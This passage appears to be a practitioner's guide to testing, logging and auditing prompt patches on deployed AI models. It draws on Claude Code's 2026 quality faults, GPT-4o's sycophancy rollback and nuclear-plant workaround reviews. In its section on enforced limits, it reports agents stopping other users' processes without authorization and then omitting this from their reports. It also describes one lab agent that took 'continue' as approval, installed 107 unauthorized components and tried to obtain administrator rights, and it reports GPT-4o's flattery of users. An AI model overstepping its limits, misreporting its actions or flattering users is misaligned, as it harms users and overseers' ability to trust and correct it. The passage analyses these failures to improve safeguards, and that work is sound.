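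One likely reason is that a judge can have a small but consistent bias, such as scoring longer replies higher. Very noisy scores hide this bias, but when the scores are precise, a statistical test can detect it and make it look like a real difference between the prompts. A judge with this bias would give the shop's 80-word limit lower scores even if customers were just as happy.

In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a finding that looked highly significant but was entirely false, even though the hypothetical researchers had combined several judges, tested them on separate data and had two people score a random subset.

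Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human ratings to estimate the judge's error and correct the larger set of scores. The simplest form shifts the judge's score by the estimated error. Suppose the judge approves 82% of 1,000 replies under the old prompt and 78% under the new one. Staff then rate a random 100 replies from each version. They approve as many of the old replies as the judge does, but 81 of the new ones where the judge approved 78, so the corrected score for the new prompt is 78 + 3 = 81%. The old prompt's score stays at 82%, so the estimated fall is one point instead of four.

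With only 100 human ratings for each version, the correction is uncertain. If staff and the judge disagree on 10% of replies, each corrected score has a standard error of at least three points, so these results can't distinguish a fall of one point from a fall of four. Four times as many ratings would halve that error. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human ratings to calculate anything, but a test for a three-point fall needs far more.

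As a rule of thumb, Arawjo also suggests that the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones should be at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The manager should repeat this check for each language and whenever the judge model changes, since a judge that is reliable in English may be much less so in Polish. Staff should rate the replies without knowing which prompt produced them, because the person who wrote a patch may be inclined to think it worked.

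## Tracing a fault in live behaviour to its cause

Even thorough tests miss some faults, and customers usually report those faults vaguely. Suppose several people tell the kitchen shop that its assistant "has got worse lately". The register lists the patches that should be active, but any of the replies they disliked may have come from an old version of the phone app, an experiment or a backup model. To find the cause, the manager needs a log of what shaped each reply.

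### What to log with each response

The most useful item in the log is a fingerprint of the effective configuration. After assembling a request, the shop's software replaces the customer's details with placeholders and hashes the rest to produce the fingerprint. The hash covers the prompt, tool definitions, settings, flags, and filter versions and thresholds. The software saves the full configuration the first time a fingerprint appears, and after that stores only the fingerprint with each response. Two responses with the same fingerprint had the same setup, apart from anything on the provider's side that the shop can't see.

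Moving one comma in the prompt produces a new fingerprint, so the shop may collect hundreds in a month, with few conversations for each. The log therefore also needs a separate hash or value for each part, so the manager can group responses by prompt or filter version.

A version number isn't enough to trace a fault to its cause when software assembles the prompt from optional parts. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) lists more than 500 strings extracted from Claude Code.

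An entry for one reply about a chipped knife might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Response ID | R-88214, also shown to the customer |
| Time and product | 9 June 2026, 14:02; web assistant 5.3 |
| Fingerprint | c41f, with separate hashes for the prompt, tools and settings |
| Model | The name that the provider returned, for every call |
| Flags and experiments | "Short greeting" on |
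| Filters and verdicts | Violence filter 7: score 0.62, threshold 0.7, passed. Output filter 3: no match, passed |
| Exceptions applied | None |
| Conversation state | 14 earlier messages, 10 of them sent to the model; idle for 5 minutes |
| Usage | Text processed, share read from cache, tool calls |

The log should record the filter's score as well as its verdict. This message scored 0.62, so the filter would have blocked it at the previous threshold of 0.5 and let it through only because the knife patch had raised that threshold. The log should also distinguish "passed" from "did not run", so that gaps in coverage are visible.

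An assistant may call several models to produce one reply. Reddit users cited in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* noticed that Claude Code passed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, a pattern visible only in its detailed logs. Usage figures can also give an early sign of trouble. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, writes that changes to Claude Code's prompts and tool definitions generally show up in the model's tool use, which becomes sometimes more efficient and sometimes less.

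The response ID connects a complaint to its log entry. When users complained about Claude Code on the forum Hacker News in April 2026, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, asked one of them to file a report through the product and post its ID. The team could then check whether there was a fault or just normal variance. A user who posted several IDs called reopening old sessions to get them "an absolute chore", so the shop should display the ID next to the reply.

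### Keeping enough of the log

These fields take up little space, so the shop can keep them for every response. The full text of conversations takes up more and contains customers' details. A random 5% sample of conversations is enough to estimate how common a fault is, but it has a 95% chance of omitting the conversation that a particular customer complains about. The shop could keep all text for 90 days, then delete everything except a sample and the conversations that led to complaints. It should sample whole conversations, because if it kept each reply with a 5% chance, it would keep all of a six-reply conversation only about once in 64 million (20⁶) such conversations.

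Short log retention can erase the period before a fault, which is the baseline for comparison. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik had Claude analyse 6,852 Claude Code session files for signs of decline, but most of the logs from January, the last good month, were gone. In the Hacker News thread, benvanik wrote that Claude Code deleted local logs after 20 days by default, and advised other users to raise the limit to 365 days. Anyone who started investigating on 20 April with 20 days of logs would have had nothing from before 31 March, by which time two of the three faults described below had already begun.

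To protect privacy, the shop can store the text separately, limit who can read it, and link it to the log by response ID. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code records similar choices. From 10 April, one kind of trace left out sensitive details unless the user opted in, and from 16 April a separate setting let users export complete requests and responses for debugging.

Faults are hard to investigate when they affect customers who opt out of logging, and those customers' configuration may also differ. Until a release on 14 April, subscribers who had turned off telemetry (automatic usage reports) got a five-minute cache instead of a one-hour one. The same release fixed a fault that made Claude Code silently drop parts of a session's transcript when it couldn't write them, for example because the disk was full. The shop's software should raise an alarm when it fails to write a log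 entry.

Someone who made a bad change may also be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The software computes each entry's code from the entry and the previous code, so altering one entry changes every later code. Every hour, the software copies the latest code to storage that the shop's engineers can't write to. The chain can't be used to detect entries that the software never wrote, so the manager still has to compare the number of entries with the provider's bill.

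If a customer's text were part of the chain, deleting the text would break the chain. The chain can instead include a hash of the text combined with a random key, and the shop deletes the key along with the text. If the hash were made from the text alone, somebody could guess a short message such as "yes" and check it against the hash.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. It eventually found three causes, all in the software around the models. They affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who used the models directly through the API.

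| Change | In force | Models | Sessions affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default | Anthropic restored the higher default |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that had been idle for over an hour | A correction in version 2.1.101 |
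| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new prompt | Anthropic removed the line in version 2.1.116 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the new default in a message inside the product and made the setting easier to see after complaints, but most users stayed on medium. One commenter in the Hacker News thread didn't know about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off.

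**The caching bug.** Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, so that the reasons for its edits remain available. To save time and money, the provider caches the part of a conversation it has already processed. After a long break the cache is empty, so the next request is slow and expensive. Anthropic wanted to shorten that one request by leaving out old reasoning, then go back to sending the full history.

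The instruction to leave out old reasoning mistakenly stayed on for the rest of the session, so on each turn Claude Code had the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was partway through using a tool, the reasoning from the current task disappeared too. The model kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Later requests also didn't match the cache because of the missing text, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly.

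Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing and went live with the new model on 16 April.

### Why the faults looked like one vague decline

By Anthropic's dates, the first two faults overlapped for twelve days, and no fault was active from 10 April until the third, the length limits, began on 16 April. A user on the default effort setting could have seen quality drop, recover and drop again, while one who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April.

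A fault that affects few sessions is also hard to see in the overall complaint rate. If a bug triples a 1% complaint rate in a tenth of sessions, the overall rate rises only to 1.2%, which could easily happen in an ordinary week. Anthropic says it at first had trouble telling the reports apart from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

Tests detected that the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind. The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' everyday use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. But Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the account, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

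Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One tested how Anthropic's servers queue messages and ran only for internal users. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

An outside analysis by benvanik found that the decline coincided precisely with the rollout of a setting that hid the model's reasoning. Cherny replied that the setting affected only the display, and that the analysis was probably distorted because transcripts saved with the setting on didn't contain the reasoning. If he is right, a field missing from the logs looked like a change in behaviour. benvanik still believed that the model was thinking less. Cherny pointed to the medium default and an earlier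 change, in February, that let the model decide how long to think, but he didn't mention the caching bug, which was active at the time.

The tests for the length limits were too narrow. During the investigation, Anthropic ran line-by-line ablations on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its size or say whether it repeated the result. It also says the line hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't identify those changes. The evidence is good enough to justify removing one line, which is easy to do, but it doesn't show how much the line harmed users' work.

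### What Anthropic promised to change

The promised controls match the three faults unevenly.

| Promise | Fault it could have caught | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Have more employees use the exact public version | Caching bug | The display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions there too |
| Give the automated code reviewer access to more code | Caching bug | The evidence is one trial on changes already known to be faulty |
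| Run broad tests on each model for every prompt change, and keep testing the effect of single lines | Length limits | No published pass mark |
| Apply model-specific changes only to the model concerned | Length limits, on the two older models | This is guidance in an instruction file, which may not block anything |
| Add trial periods, broader tests and gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence | Lower default | Someone must first recognize the risk; Anthropic had thought of the caching change as an efficiency improvement |

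In the code review trial, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it. Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which would determine whether engineers take its warnings seriously.

Anthropic also said it had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It promised nothing about logs of individual responses, but later releases added some of the missing information. According to Anthropic's release notes, version 2.1.117 of Claude Code added the effort level to several kinds of usage record, so a customer can compare requests made at different levels. In August, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (2026), Claude Code began showing how much of a session came from the cache and how often the cache had failed. A steady run of failures after an hour's break would have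 been a strong clue to the caching bug.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have caused the problem.

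These changes were in the model's training, so OpenAI could not undo them by deleting a line. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.6 points above a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering reply 0.25 points above the honest one. The honest reply still leads by 0.35 with one new signal and by 0.1 with two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.15, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing the new signals one at a time, or even in pairs, would not have revealed the problem.

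Before release, OpenAI's evaluations of the finished model generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used as a reward in training the update, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

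The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt patch was useful because it was faster than replacing the model. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed the patch once the model it was meant to correct was no longer in use.

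OpenAI stopped the harm by returning to the old model, which didn't require knowing which change was responsible. The rollback also left the cause uncertain, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. Anthropic reversed its changes separately and could say more about each, but some users had a worse product for weeks while it looked for the causes.

### From a complaint to a cause

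On 3 June, an engineer at the kitchen shop cuts costs by sending the assistant's model only the last ten messages of a conversation. On 9 June, a manager adds a prompt patch that tells the assistant to get the order number before discussing a refund. A week later, complaints have risen from 1% of conversations to 1.5%, and most customers who complain say only that the assistant is annoying.

The manager compares complaint rates across prompt versions, models, filter versions and types of conversation, and one comparison stands out.

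| Dates | Up to ten messages | More than ten messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 June | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 9 to 15 June | 1.0% (126 of 12,600) | 6.0% (84 of 1,400) |

Most of the complaints still came from short conversations, so counts alone would have misled her. Because she has made many comparisons, she treats this one as a lead and checks it against the next few days' complaints.

To compare the complaints with the change log, she lists every change from the weeks before the rise, including the provider's release notes and code updates that nobody thought would affect replies. Where possible, she uses the date each customer's fingerprint changed, because some people update the phone app days after a release. The new patch matches the date of the rise, and the shortened history matches the group of conversations, so she keeps both as possible causes.

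She replays 50 saved requests from long conversations that led to complaints and 50 from long conversations that didn't. She sends each to the same model five times, with the refund tool disconnected. In the first group, the assistant often asks for an order number that the customer has already given.

The exact saved requests reproduce the fault, so the cause is probably in what the shop sends. If they hadn't reproduced it, she would have looked for a change at the provider or in the output filter. She also has an engineer rebuild the requests with the current software, since any difference between the saved and rebuilt versions is another clue. This comparison could have helped Anthropic, because every saved request in an affected session would have contained the instruction to discard old reasoning, whatever the engineers saw on their own machines.

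**It helps to reverse the suspected changes one at a time, then together.** The table shows how often the assistant repeated the question when the manager replayed the conversations that led to complaints.

| | Full history | Last ten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 2% | 3% |
| With the patch | 4% | 60% |

Reversing either the patch or the change that shortened the history almost eliminates the fault. The customer gave the order number early on, the software dropped that message, and the patch made the assistant ask for the number again. If the manager had tried only one reversal, she might have deleted a useful patch and kept the shortened history, which would cause trouble again as soon as another patch relied on an early message.

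Two changes can also each cause the same fault independently. Reversing only one then leaves the fault in place, so both appear harmless until somebody reverses them together. With more than three or four suspected changes, a screening design saves work.

The shop keeps both changes but has its software add the order number to every request. To confirm the repair in production, the manager tracks complaints from long conversations, where the fault occurred, instead of the overall complaint rate. At 200 long conversations a day, she would expect about 12 complaints a day if the fault remained and about two if it were gone, so a few days should be enough to tell.

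She also checks who has received the repair. Anthropic fixed the caching bug in a new version of Claude Code, so anyone who had left an old version running for days presumably still had the bug. Some users may also have kept the lower default after 7 April, when Anthropic says it reversed that change. In its notes for version 2.1.117, released about two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that the default for Pro and Max subscribers on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 "is now high (was medium)". The reversal may have reached only other customers at first. In early April, Cherny had mentioned plans to test a high default for Teams and Enterprise users.

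When the repair is a deletion, the manager searches captured live requests for the exact text. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that the length instructions were still in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrases quoted from that user, such as "short and concise", are general advice on brevity and don't include the line with the 25-word and 100-word limits, so the report doesn't confirm that this line remained. InfoQ also treats the success of the user's workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround addressed five problems at once, including a rule about rereading files.

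Anthropic's changelog entries for 10 to 18 April don't mention the line, so customers couldn't have learned from them that it had been added. Piebald's collection records the prompt text in each version, but a program can contain a string without including it in a given request. A request captured from version 2.1.116 would show whether the line was still reaching the model in that configuration.

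## Reviewing the whole set and removing what is no longer needed

The kitchen shop stopped its assistant from repeatedly asking for order numbers by having its software add the number to every request. This worked, but it added another patch, and nobody removed an old one. Release reviews cover one change at a time and investigations cover one fault at a time, so the shop needs a separate, regular review of all forty patches together.

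### What leftover instructions cost

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured how instruction files affect coding agents. They gave four models 300 tasks from popular software projects that had no such file, and 138 tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written one. The models tried each task with and without a file, and a task counted as solved if the resulting code passed the task's tests.

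| File, compared with no file | Average change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, popular projects | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Written by a model, smaller projects | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Written by developers, smaller projects | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | At most +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, but the cost increases for model-written files are. Mason cites the study as showing that model-written instructions reduce performance, but the revised paper's figures don't establish that. They show that extra instructions raise the cost without a clear benefit. The instructions may also lower success slightly, but the figures are inconclusive on this.

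The cost rose largely because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 produced 22% more reasoning text on the popular projects when it had a model-written file. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project.

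Some results, however, show benefits from instruction files. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which these files reduced running time and the amount of text that agents produced. Khatri's own experiment found something similar in one project, whose file warned that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% faster. The pattern held in only four of five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the experiment, so it needs confirmation. But it makes sense that a short line can save more time than it takes to read if it contains a fact that an agent would need a long time to discover.

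All these studies concern coding agents, which may take dozens of steps per task. A customer-service assistant takes fewer, so an unnecessary line probably adds less to its costs.

### How nuclear inspectors review temporary changes

When equipment in a nuclear plant stops working as designed, operators may compensate by hand until it is repaired. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this an operator workaround. The NRC's inspection procedure *Operator Workarounds* (2002) required inspectors to review the cumulative effects of a plant's workarounds twice a year. They considered whether the workarounds together made a system less reliable or easier to misuse, whether they affected several safety systems, and whether operators could still respond correctly and in time to an accident.

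The procedure also warned inspectors about workarounds that a plant had adopted as its long-term solution and might therefore have stopped tracking. The shop would have the same problem if somebody copied the copper pan instruction into the standard template for new prompts and closed its register entry.

The NRC later reduced this requirement. Its *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2014) required inspectors to review at least one workaround a year, taking into account the cumulative effects of the others. It explained that too many workarounds make operators less effective in an emergency and give them more chances to make mistakes. In December 2016, the NRC deleted the one-a-year requirement while revising mandatory and discretionary wording. The revision history gives no evidence that workarounds had become less of a problem.

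In the current edition, the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), inspectors must sample two temporary or permanent modifications at each site every year. They consider whether the plant has taken account of connected systems and of other measures that compensate for faults. For detailed guidance, the edition refers them to the NRC's *Plant Modifications*, which asks them to check three kinds of evidence for a temporary modification:

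- tags on the equipment and marks on the control-room drawings, so that operators know about the change
- the results of tests after installation, including the effect on connected systems
- the tests planned for after removal.

That guidance prioritizes several temporary modifications on a single system and modifications that require workarounds. It also warns that similar modifications to several systems could make them all fail from the same cause. The shop runs that risk if it copies one faulty line into the prompts of the web assistant and the phone app.

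These procedures describe what inspectors should do but don't measure whether it prevents accidents. Plants have also made changes that never went through the approved process. Utilities Service Alliance's *After focus on t-mods, success for USA plants* (2019) reports that industry evaluators had criticized several of the group's plants for unauthorized temporary modifications. The group had once found examples at its plants, including a stray drain hose and improper fasteners on an air-conditioning unit.

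The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. A nuclear plant has a written design basis that specifies what each safety system must do, so an inspector can judge a modification against it. The shop has only the tests and intended effects it has written down itself. Engineers can also trace which pipes and cables a modification touches, but a line in a prompt can influence any reply. Plant operators can tell an inspector that they have too many workarounds to remember, whereas an overloaded model just produces worse replies.

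Unlike a reactor's operators, the shop's manager can test a removal on a copy. She can delete a line and run thousands of conversations overnight, so she can review every patch, while NRC inspectors review a sample. The NRC's 2022 guidance budgeted eight hours per modification, or 16 to 48 hours for two to six. At that rate, forty patches would take 320 hours, so she needs a quick first pass to decide which ones deserve more time.

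### When to hold a review

The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2023) combines reviews of different depth: a trend review every six months, at least four follow-ups on selected issues each year, and a team inspection every two years. The shop could hold a full review every six months and also when one of these events occurs:

- **A new model.** The manager should start when the provider announces that it will retire the old model, while she can still run both.
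- **A new product.** When the shop launches its phone app, somebody has to decide which of the web assistant's patches the app needs. Copying them all would bring over patches for faults that the app may not have.
- **Too many open patches.** If the limit is 45, the forty-sixth patch triggers a review. An urgent fix can go live first, but the review must follow within two weeks.

No study gives the right limit, so the number serves mainly to prompt a review. Staff may get around it by joining two patches with "and", so the manager should count each instruction that could be removed separately. A second limit, on the number of patches per subject, would follow the NRC, which gives priority to several modifications to one system. For example, five lines about refunds deserve a review sooner than fifteen lines that never apply to the same reply.

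The reviewer should count the patches and exceptions in the live configuration instead of trusting the total in the register. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an automated review checker whose stated number of rules didn't match the number in use.

For the first pass, the manager groups the patches, filter thresholds and exceptions by the replies they can affect, then reads each group together. Exceptions may already have expiry dates, but reading them with the patches can reveal combinations she might miss when renewing each exception separately. For example, the trade exemption may be harmless until a new prompt line tells the assistant to include more contact details. Someone who didn't write the patches should join her, since authors tend to remember the original complaint better than the side effects.

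### Five possible decisions

Each patch should leave the review with a decision and a reason.

| Decision | When it fits | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The fault returns without the patch, and no better repair is available | A line telling the assistant to give delivery times in working days |
| Narrow | The patch is useful but applies too widely | The 80-word limit, which no longer applies to replies that quote the returns policy |
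| Merge | Several lines cover the same subject | The refund patch and the approval patch, which become one instruction |
| Delete | The cause has gone, and tests show an acceptable loss | The copper pan line, once the database is correct |
| Replace | The fault still matters, but another repair is more reliable | The line that makes the assistant ask for an order number, once the software supplies it |

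The manager should first ask whether the problem that led to the patch still exists, because there is little point in rewording a patch that nobody needs. Keeping a patch also requires setting a new review date. Otherwise keeping it becomes the easy choice, since people gain little personally from deleting one.

Mason recommends merging for the 13 overlaps in Claude Code's prompt. Merging preserves the meaning but changes an instruction's wording and position, so the merged line has to pass the tests of every line it replaces.

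A replacement can be a corrected database, a permission rule, a filter or further training. The shop can't retrain a rented model, but it can report the fault to the provider and check the next version. It should keep the old patch until the replacement works. Both are active for a short time, so the manager should also test them together.

### Replacing written rules with enforced limits

Prompt lines that forbid actions that could do serious damage do influence agents, but *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that they are far from reliable. In each of its 268 test situations, an agent needed something that another task was already using, such as disk space or a meeting room. The agent was able to stop the other task, but the user hadn't authorized it to do so. An ideal agent would look for another way or ask the user.

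Across 17 models and three agent programs, agents completed their own task and left the other task broken in 44.5% of runs. A model that examined the full records judged that agents had interfered deliberately in 57.1% of them.

The researchers then added a sentence with the request "please avoid affecting existing processes or workloads". Deliberate interference fell by 6.93 percentage points in matched comparisons, but still occurred in 49.9% of runs. A different sentence authorizing agents to stop other processes raised interference by 7.71 points. Neither sentence much changed how often agents recognized the conflict, so the wording mainly affected what they did about it.

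The agents' reports were a poor check. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done to the other task in its final message. The protective sentence didn't lower this share.

The researchers designed these situations to cause conflicts, so the percentages don't estimate how often such damage happens in ordinary use. Most combinations of case and instruction had only one run. The protective sentence was also a general request, and a firm rule naming the forbidden action might have worked better. But agents given the sentence still interfered deliberately in about half of their runs, so it was not a reliable safeguard.

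*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case with a more specific prohibition. An agent in a university lab recommended installing a software tool. A second agent that checked its work objected, and the head of the lab decided against the tool. The second agent sent the first a written order to stand down, and the first acknowledged it.

Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded an article about the same tool for discussion, then told the agent to "continue", meaning it should keep talking. The agent treated this as approval. Within twelve minutes it had installed 107 unauthorized components and overwritten the list of its own skills. It then tried to use administrator rights, but a permission limit blocked it. The head of the lab noticed and told it to stop. The second agent found part of the damage in a routine review the next day, but the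 rest was not found until a detailed inspection days later.

The written rules conflicted. One required the agent to ask first about anything uncertain, while another required it to "be resourceful before asking". Nobody can tell from this single incident whether the article, the ambiguous word or the conflicting rules caused the installation. But the order to stand down was only a message in the agent's history, and no software enforced it. Cuadros and Maiga recommend turning such refusals into limits that software enforces, and requiring new authorization whenever an agent needs greater privileges.

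An enforced limit must also be beyond the agent's control. The installer in the lab normally asked for confirmation, but the agent chose an option that skipped this step. The permission limit worked because the agent couldn't switch it off.

These results may seem to contradict Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that coding agents generally followed their instruction files. For example, agents used one tool an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. This may be because using a recommended tool helps an agent finish its task, whereas leaving another task alone can prevent the agent from finishing its own. If so, written rules are weakest when following them would keep the agent from finishing, which is also when the shop most needs them.

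The shop's refund tool could require an approval number that only the staff's system can issue. Unlike the £50 limit, this would cover small refunds too. It would stop unapproved payments whatever the model wrote, but it couldn't stop the assistant from promising a refund. So the shop still needs the merged refund line, with an output filter to catch some of the promises that get through. Xie and colleagues recommend similar limits for agents on shared computers, including separate work areas, quotas, and access to only what the task requires.

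### Showing that a deletion is acceptable

Before testing a deletion, the manager should write down the largest loss she would accept. She should then delete the line only if the test shows, with reasonable confidence, that the real loss is smaller. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test will rarely detect a significant difference even if the loss is large.

In Khatri's experiment, Claude Code solved 53.3% of tasks without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Neither difference was significant, but Khatri's simulations showed that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

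Khatri therefore also calculated upper limits on the effect from the data, which were 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but treats these as descriptive because there were so few tasks. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

Suppose the shop is willing to lose at most two points to delete a line about tone. The manager runs the same conversations with and without the line, and 10% of the outcomes change. The table shows two possible results.

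| | 500 conversations | 2,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Passed only with the line | 26 | 105 |
| Passed only without the line | 24 | 95 |
| Estimated loss from deletion | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Upper limit on the loss (95% confidence) | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Acceptable? | Not shown | Yes |

The upper limit is the estimated loss plus 1.645 standard errors. For 2,000 conversations, this is

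0.005 + 1.645 × √((0.10 − 0.005²) / 2,000) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points.

Neither test shows a significant difference, but only the larger one justifies the deletion. If deleting the line makes no difference, the manager needs about 1,540 conversations for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below two percentage points: (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02². Showing that it is below one point would take four times as many.

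Small losses from deletions can add up, just as losses from patches do, so the manager should also compare the final prompt with the one from before the review, using a single limit for the total loss. This comparison can also catch cases where she 
deleted both copies of a needed instruction because each seemed useless when removed alone. At later reviews she should also compare the prompt with an older version, or the shop could lose two points every six months without ever failing a test.

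If only 1% of customers ask about copper pans, the assistant could get every one of those questions wrong and the deletion would still pass the first test. The manager therefore needs a second test, with its own limit, that contains only conversations the line could affect.

### Faults too rare to measure directly

For a serious fault, an acceptable rate may be so low that the manager expects to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, she needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

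n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

By the rule of three, showing that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. If the checker notices only 80% of failures, the test needs 37,500 trials with no detected failures instead of 30,000.

The trials also have to be relevant. Suppose the shop added a line after the pressure cooker incident that forbids advice to open the lid before the pressure has dropped. If one conversation in 200 is about pressure cookers, only ten of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations are relevant, and collecting 30,000 relevant ones would take more than eight years. Removing the line for live customers during that time would also put them at risk.

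**Replayed conversations** provide useful but limited evidence. If the shop keeps 90 days of text, it has about 900 relevant conversations, and 900 passes would put the failure rate below about 1 in 300. Running each conversation 33 times would produce nearly 30,000 replies, but these would not all be independent trials. The repetitions would show how much the replies to those questions vary, but would not test questions that no customer asked. The manager should also score only the next reply at each point, because the customer's later messages respond to what the old assistant wrote.

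She can add deliberately difficult cases, such as a customer who insists that the manual allows early opening, or one who mentions halfway through a long conversation that the lid is stuck. If the assistant fails such cases only when the line is missing, perhaps a few hundred trials will be enough to give her a reason to keep it.

If nothing fails, the conclusion is weaker. Suppose difficult cases fail at least 50 times as often as ordinary ones. If 600 difficult cases run without a failure, their failure rate is below 1 in 200, which would mean the ordinary rate is below 1 in 10,000. But the factor of 50 is an assumption, and the shop can check it only against faults it has already seen. If the true factor is five, the same result shows only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary cases fail.

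Difficult cases also have to suit the current model. A case the assistant always passes or always fails can't show whether a line helps. Of the 15 tasks both agents attempted in Khatri's experiment, six were in the informative range for only one agent. When the shop changes models, the manager should look for new difficult cases before concluding from the old ones that a line no longer matters.

It may be better for the shop's software to refer customers to the manufacturer's instructions or a member of staff whenever it recognizes a question about opening a pressure cooker, rather than rely on either the line or these statistics. The software can still fail to recognize a question, so the line should stay as a second safeguard until tests show that the software catches unusual wordings too.

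Once a deletion passes its tests, the shop releases it gradually, like any other change, and repeats the relevant tests on the live version. The entry stays in the register, marked as removed, with the exact text, the date, the test results and the conditions for restoring it. If the assistant again stops recommending copper pans, or starts recommending one the shop doesn't sell, whoever gets the complaint can find the old line and why it was removed.

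## What regulators, customers and the public can check

The kitchen shop's register is self-reported. Suppose a restaurant chain with a trade account complains that the assistant promised one of its cooks a refund last Tuesday. The shop sends the chain its merged refund line, which tells the assistant to promise nothing before staff decide. The chain can read the text, but it can't tell whether that text was in the prompt last Tuesday or whether the model follows it. An outsider needs separate evidence of what the text says, whether it was in force, and whether it had the claimed effect.

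### What policymakers expect of prompts

Policies on system prompts mostly deal with access to the text. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers, selected from 923 records, and sorted the papers' claims about system-level instructions into eight goals. The literature contains contradictory claims about every goal.

| Goal | A claim in favour | A claim against |
|---|---|---|
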